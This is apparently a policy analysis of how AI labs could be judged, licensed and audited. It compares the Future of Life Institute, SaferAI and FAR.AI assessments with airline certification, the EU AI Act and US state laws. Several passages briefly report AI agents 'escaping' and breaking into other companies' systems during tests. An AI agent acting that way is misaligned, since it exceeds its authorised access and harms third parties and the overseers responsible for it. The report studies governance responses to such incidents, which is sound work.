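Research that protects open-weight models would be especially valuable, because a downloaded model comes without the developer's filters. Gleave is optimistic about removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. He also has high hopes for GRAM, a method AE Studio and Anthropic developed to confine expert knowledge to particular parts of a model. GRAM is an example of a careful lab working on a problem that matters less for its own closed models. It will reduce the total risk only if the developers of open models adopt it and attackers can't easily put the knowledge back.

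### Should a careful lab be at the frontier?

Anthropic's founding rationale is strongest if a careful lab takes the place of a worse one. In the invented example, the best lab adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. If there is more than a 10% chance that a lab with a 1% risk would otherwise take its place, the world is safer with the careful lab.

It is hard to tell how often one lab displaces another. OpenAI stayed at the frontier after Anthropic's founders left, so the number of labs went up. Anthropic may have taken customers, investors and researchers who would otherwise have strengthened a less careful company. But if those people and that money had been spread among the existing labs, there might have been no lab in Anthropic's place, and some of Anthropic's staff might have made the rest of the industry more careful.

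There is better evidence that careful labs show what is feasible. FAR.AI has written a Minimal Standard for Safeguards consisting only of defences that developers already use, so a company that falls short can't claim the standard is unattainable. Governments could require their AI suppliers to meet it, or use it to decide which models to test most closely. Because the standard goes no further than the best existing practice, a lab that improves its own safeguards also makes a stricter standard possible.

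Varian's analysis suggests why one careful lab matters legally. In the weakest-link case, he finds that making companies pay whenever the system fails does not generally produce the right amount of care. Instead, a court has to set a standard of due care and make companies pay only if they fell below it. To set that standard, the court needs to know what a reasonably careful company could have done, and a careful lab's working safeguards are good evidence of that. But Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol both held against FAR.AI's attacks, so either company alone could have shown that such protection was feasible.

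It is less clear whether a careful lab's example makes the others safer for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence on how well these work in the long term is limited. It also predicts that competition between countries will discourage precautions, especially where a government thinks its rivals are not taking them.

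The main objection to a careful lab at the frontier is that it adds another competitor. In the racing model, adding teams increases the danger, and a lab that releases better AI systems pushes its rivals to hurry. Gleave and his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, agreed that most of the current risk comes from possible reckless racing, while careful deployment could contain the danger of terrible misuse. If they are right, a lab's effect on the speed of the race could easily matter more than its own accidents.

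Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is leading other labs, not just keeping up with them. In Raschka's comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 was the most capable public model on 3 December, and earlier Claude models had been the first to reach the scores of the two leading open-weight models. This doesn't prove that Anthropic made its rivals faster, because another lab might have reached the same level soon afterwards. But a careful lab's progress also helps less careful labs if they learn from its models' outputs, as in distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, which should reduce this effect.

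The belief that someone worse will get there first can also be mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb of unprecedented power and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on one, so he spoke to colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. An AI lab has better information than Rotblat had, because it can observe its rivals' products, but it still has to guess what those rivals would do if it slowed down.

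In the invented example, even a small influence on rivals could decide whether the careful lab reduces the total risk. If nobody would have replaced the careful lab, it offsets its own 0.1% risk by reducing every other lab's risk by about 2%. If it replaces a lab with a 1% risk, it still reduces the total unless it raises every other lab's risk by more than about 18%. Nobody has measured either effect, since that would require knowing what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

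A careful lab can provide most of the benefits without being in front, however. It only has to be close enough to win customers from less careful companies and to test safeguards on models as capable as theirs. A lab that stayed a little behind its rivals could do both, and it would put less pressure on them to hurry. The case for a careful lab near the frontier is therefore stronger than the case for one that keeps advancing it.

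## Can labs be judged one by one in practice?

An exception for careful labs is only useful if someone can decide which labs qualify and withdraw it when a lab stops qualifying. The standard has to be fixed, because otherwise labs are only ranked against each other. Someone outside the lab has to verify the facts, and a change of management, policy or product has to lead to a new review. A lab that fails to meet the standard also has to lose something that matters to it, such as the right to keep operating.

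Outside graders provide only some of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) marks companies against absolute standards, but the institute admits that it cannot verify companies' official reports and has to assume they are truthful. The index doesn't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. A company that fails the index suffers only some damage to its reputation.

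### How the United States licenses airlines

Aviation regulators have judged private operators one by one for decades. In the United States, an airline may not carry paying passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. The FAA approves aircraft designs separately, so two airlines that fly the same Boeing jet each need their own certificate. Most AI tests resemble the design approval because they assess models, while the blanket verdict is about the labs themselves.

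Federal regulations set the standard, which is the same for every applicant planning the same kind of operation. An airline normally has to have qualified people in five management posts, including a director of safety. FAA inspectors check the company's manuals and then watch it operate, for example on proving flights without paying passengers. Once the airline is in business, they can inspect it at any time.

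The certificate does not expire, but the airline must tell the FAA within ten days of any change or vacancy in the five posts, and it needs further approval before it flies a new type of aircraft. The FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate if the airline stops meeting the standard.

The system can still act too late. In May 1996 a plane belonging to ValuJet, a fast-growing low-cost airline, crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. An internal FAA report in February had recommended that the agency consider recertifying ValuJet. The airline stopped flying in June under an agreement with the FAA and resumed in September. Federal investigators criticised the FAA's oversight and blamed the crash partly on ValuJet's failure to supervise a maintenance contractor. Anthropic made a mistake similar to ValuJet's when it failed to check Irregular's test environments.

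Most of this system could be adapted to AI. Inspectors, a duty to report changes and the power to stop an operation don't depend on a complete science of AI risk. The standard is harder to copy, because aviation's rules come from long experience with accidents. Stelling and colleagues note that AI companies have to prepare for dangers that have not yet appeared, some of which could be irreversible. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models.

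SaferAI's scores show the same contrast. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing risks and setting limits. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can draw on other industries, while risk analysis may need methods that are still being developed.

Open weights also make AI companies different from airlines. Grounding an airline stops its flights, but revoking an AI company's licence would not stop people from using open-weight models they had already downloaded. The licensing decision for such models therefore has to come before release.

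### Where to set the bar

The published scores show how much depends on the standard.

| Measure | Bar | Who passes |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, overall | B (3.0) | None of nine companies |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | C (2.0) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Future of Life Institute, by domain | C in all six domains | None of nine companies |
| SaferAI, safety frameworks | 50% | None of twelve companies |
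| SaferAI, safety frameworks | 30% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| FAR.AI, attacks on safeguards | No universal attack found | Two of four models (Anthropic's and OpenAI's) |

By the institute's scores, every lab is unfit if fitness requires a B, but at least one is fit if it requires only a C. Two people could therefore accept every grade and still disagree about whether any lab is fit.

Google DeepMind clears the threshold for a C by 0.01 points. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, one reviewer marking it a single step lower in two domains would have put it below the threshold. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so each grade counted for even more. A decision to shut down or spare a company shouldn't depend on such a small difference. A licensing body could require a clear margin above the threshold, or look more closely at any company near it.

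Judging labs one by one also requires deciding whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Under an overall average, Anthropic's B+ for information sharing helps offset its D+ for existential safety. The FAA, by contrast, doesn't let an airline make up for bad maintenance with good pilots. If companies needed at least a C in every domain, all nine would fail, because none reaches a C for existential safety. If that domain were excluded, Anthropic and OpenAI would pass, but Google DeepMind would fail on governance.

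SaferAI's results need a different caution. A framework combining the best parts of all twelve would score 54%, just above a 50% bar. A framework that fails at 50% falls well short of what the industry could already write down, but failing doesn't show that its author is exceptionally careless.

FAR.AI's test is more reliable for failing models than for passing them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that resisting the test's attacks is "not a certificate of safety", partly because the testers withheld some attacks. But a model that fails to block attacks that other developers already block has clearly fallen short. A regulator could use the test to reject models long before it knew enough to declare any of them safe.

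Ideally, the bar would follow from how much risk society is willing to accept. Suppose the limit for all labs together were a 0.01% chance of catastrophe a year. If there were five labs with independent risks, each could have a risk of about 0.002%. If five more labs opened, the limit for each would fall to about 0.001%, so a lab could go from fit to unfit without changing anything. Even the best of the five invented labs in the previous section, with a yearly risk of 0.1%, would have about 50 times the risk allowed by the 0.002% limit.

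Nobody can measure a lab's risk that precisely, so any workable bar will have to use proxies for it, such as particular safeguards, tests and management posts. The choice of proxies will be partly arbitrary, but the regulator should at least publish it before seeing the results. Otherwise, anyone can choose a bar that produces the verdict they want.

### What the EU can do

The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) described the few existing governance frameworks for general-purpose AI as focusing largely on transparency and risk assessment. Outsiders learn more about each company from such rules, but the rules don't necessarily lead to a verdict on it.

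The EU's AI Act now goes further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, 3% would be $1.2 billion. Companies don't need a licence before they start, so it is up to the Commission to find a fault.

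Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the most advanced models. In September 2026, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they have to show that they comply another way.

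Whether a company signed the code is a poor guide to whether it is fit. Mistral signed the whole code but came last in the institute's index, and Meta came fourth without signing any of it. xAI signed the chapter most relevant to catastrophic risk and got an F.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. It later asked for more detail, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both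 companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only asked questions and was still assessing the answers.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents broke into other companies' systems during tests, before any customer was involved. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the EU will be able to judge a lab only on what it sells, which leaves out some of its most dangerous work.

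The case could also penalise openness. Meta and Google had similar break-ins and said less about them, yet Bloomberg names only Anthropic and OpenAI as targets. Anthropic and OpenAI may deserve an investigation, but a regulator should ask every developer the same questions.

Verification is weak too. Uuk's newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, describes an open letter arguing that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The letter, which Stuart Russell joined, calls on the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, such as those about computing power and test results. Russell also helped grade the companies for the institute, so this is not independent evidence, but the institute's admission that it can't verify company claims supports the point.

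### What American laws can do

California's SB 53 holds each company to its own promises. Governor Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and risk fines if they break it, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

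Suppose one company promises to test whether each of its models can help someone make biological weapons, and misses a test. Another promises only to "consider" testing and never does any. The first has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't, although the second is more dangerous. The law can therefore show whether a company keeps its word, which is relevant to trust, but not whether it is safe enough.

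Two further California laws, both signed in September 2026, deal with auditors. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which will assess the risks of AI systems. The agency can also suspend or end a designation, for example because of a conflict of interest. But no developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

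Developers do have one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, having been audited under the state's standards is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This benefit will appeal most to companies that expect to pass. The least careful labs have the least reason to take part, but they matter most if attackers can choose the weakest model.

The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may audit compliance with state AI law from 2029. The agency can investigate auditors on the register and remove them. So California will have a way to judge auditors one by one before it has one for AI developers.

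From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. OpenAI would have missed such a deadline in its Medicare incident, because it told Australia at least ten days after finding out. Illinois has gone further than California on audits. Its SB 315 requires them every year from 2028, whether or not a company volunteers.

Voluntary arrangements cover part of the time until then. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord includes Meta, which stayed out of the EU's code, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

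Anthropic and OpenAI promised that same month to accept evaluators working inside their labs, who could verify much more. They might see models that a company uses internally and never sells. But the company can also limit what they examine, as OpenAI did with METR after the Hugging Face attack. And unless the evaluators can stop a release or report to someone who can, a bad finding may have no consequence.

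As of December 2026, the EU is the only one of these authorities that has both a legal standard and the power to inspect a company's models and keep them off the market. It has not yet used that power to reach a public verdict on any frontier lab.

### How long a verdict lasts

The Future of Life Institute has graded seven of the labs three times within a year. The July 2025 scores come from its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*.

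| Lab | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

With the bar at a C, only one verdict changed during the year: Google DeepMind went from failing to passing. With the bar at a D (1.0), five changed. Z.ai and DeepSeek each went from failing to passing and back again, and xAI went from passing to failing. So the verdicts on the leading labs were fairly stable, while those on labs near the lower bar often changed in the next edition.

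Rankings are less stable than scores. In December only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, which helps explain how xAI could fall from fourth to seventh by July while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Meta's score rose by a modest 0.22 points, but xAI's fell by 0.52, which is harder to dismiss even if the institute marked more strictly.

Even six months can be too long. The July 2026 index relied on evidence from before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins, so a customer or minister who read it when it came out lacked some of the most important facts about the two top labs. An annual audit would have the same weakness unless something could bring it forward.

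A better arrangement, modelled on the airline system, would keep regular reviews but also trigger one early after certain events. For an AI lab, these could include a serious incident, a much more capable model, a weaker safety framework or the departure of the executive responsible for risk. Anthropic's rewrite of its pause commitment in February 2026 would have led to a review under such a rule. A stock-market listing might also justify one, since it changes whom the managers answer to.

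A single verdict on a lab may also be too broad. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way a company offers a model, because different customers may get different protections. It also asks companies to report how they reassess safeguards when new findings emerge. A lab could then keep its approval for an ordinary chatbot while losing it for a version with weaker filters. Separate verdicts would be fairer than a single one, but a lab that managed its internal testing badly would still need to be judged as a whole.

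### Would licensing protect the incumbents?

Licensing can favour companies that are already large. Suppose an audit costs $5 million. That is about 0.01% of annual revenue for a company earning $40 billion, but nearly 5% for Z.ai, which earned $105 million in 2025. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 records a similar concern from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, which wrote that the industry was still developing and that audits were costly.

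Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was well below that, yet its models were only months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The EU's approach seems better because its strictest duties depend on how advanced a model is. A small company with a dangerous model would have to meet every duty, without the rules imposing high costs on a start-up making a modest product. Public money could pay for some of the small company's audits.

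Fewer competitors might also make the remaining ones safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, adding teams raises the risk of disaster, so a licence that kept some companies out could reduce it. But the licence would leave more power with the few companies that received one, and Mistral objects to this when it warns against decisions behind closed doors. That concentration of power is easier to justify for models that could cause mass casualties than for ordinary software.

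A more serious danger is that the incumbents will help set a standard they already meet. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with safety experts. The engineers' knowledge is useful, since a regulator that doesn't understand the technology will write bad rules, but the engineers have little reason to propose a standard their own employers would fail. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard has the same limitation because it consists of existing defences. It can raise the laggards to the leaders' level without showing that the leaders are safe enough.

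The industry has not entirely welcomed audits. Another analysis by the California State Assembly says that several technology trade associations opposed an earlier version of SB 813, while AI safety groups supported it. But trade associations have members of many sizes, so we can't tell from their opposition what the largest labs wanted.

### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a company for its income has a reason to be lenient. SB 813 lets the company under assessment pay the auditor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This bars a company from paying extra for a pass, but an auditor that fails a client may still lose next year's contract. That pressure is stronger for auditors of frontier labs because they have few other potential clients.

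The prospect of a job can influence auditors as much as fees do. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work at a lab can therefore make a good impression during the audit and apply afterwards. But few people have the necessary skills, and a long ban might discourage some of them from becoming auditors.

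There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors makes a difference. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

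AI regulators could copy the random assignment and the central fund, with the labs paying in. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because two teams testing an AI model may use different methods and honestly disagree, whereas two inspectors measuring the same chimney should get similar results. The reform would therefore work best for things that are easy to check, such as whether a company ran a promised test or switched on its monitors.

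For now, outsiders who assess labs tend to have either independence or access. The Future of Life Institute can criticise any lab freely but sees only what the labs disclose, while METR had access inside OpenAI, but on terms OpenAI set. An inspector with legal powers could examine even a lab that had never volunteered for outside review.
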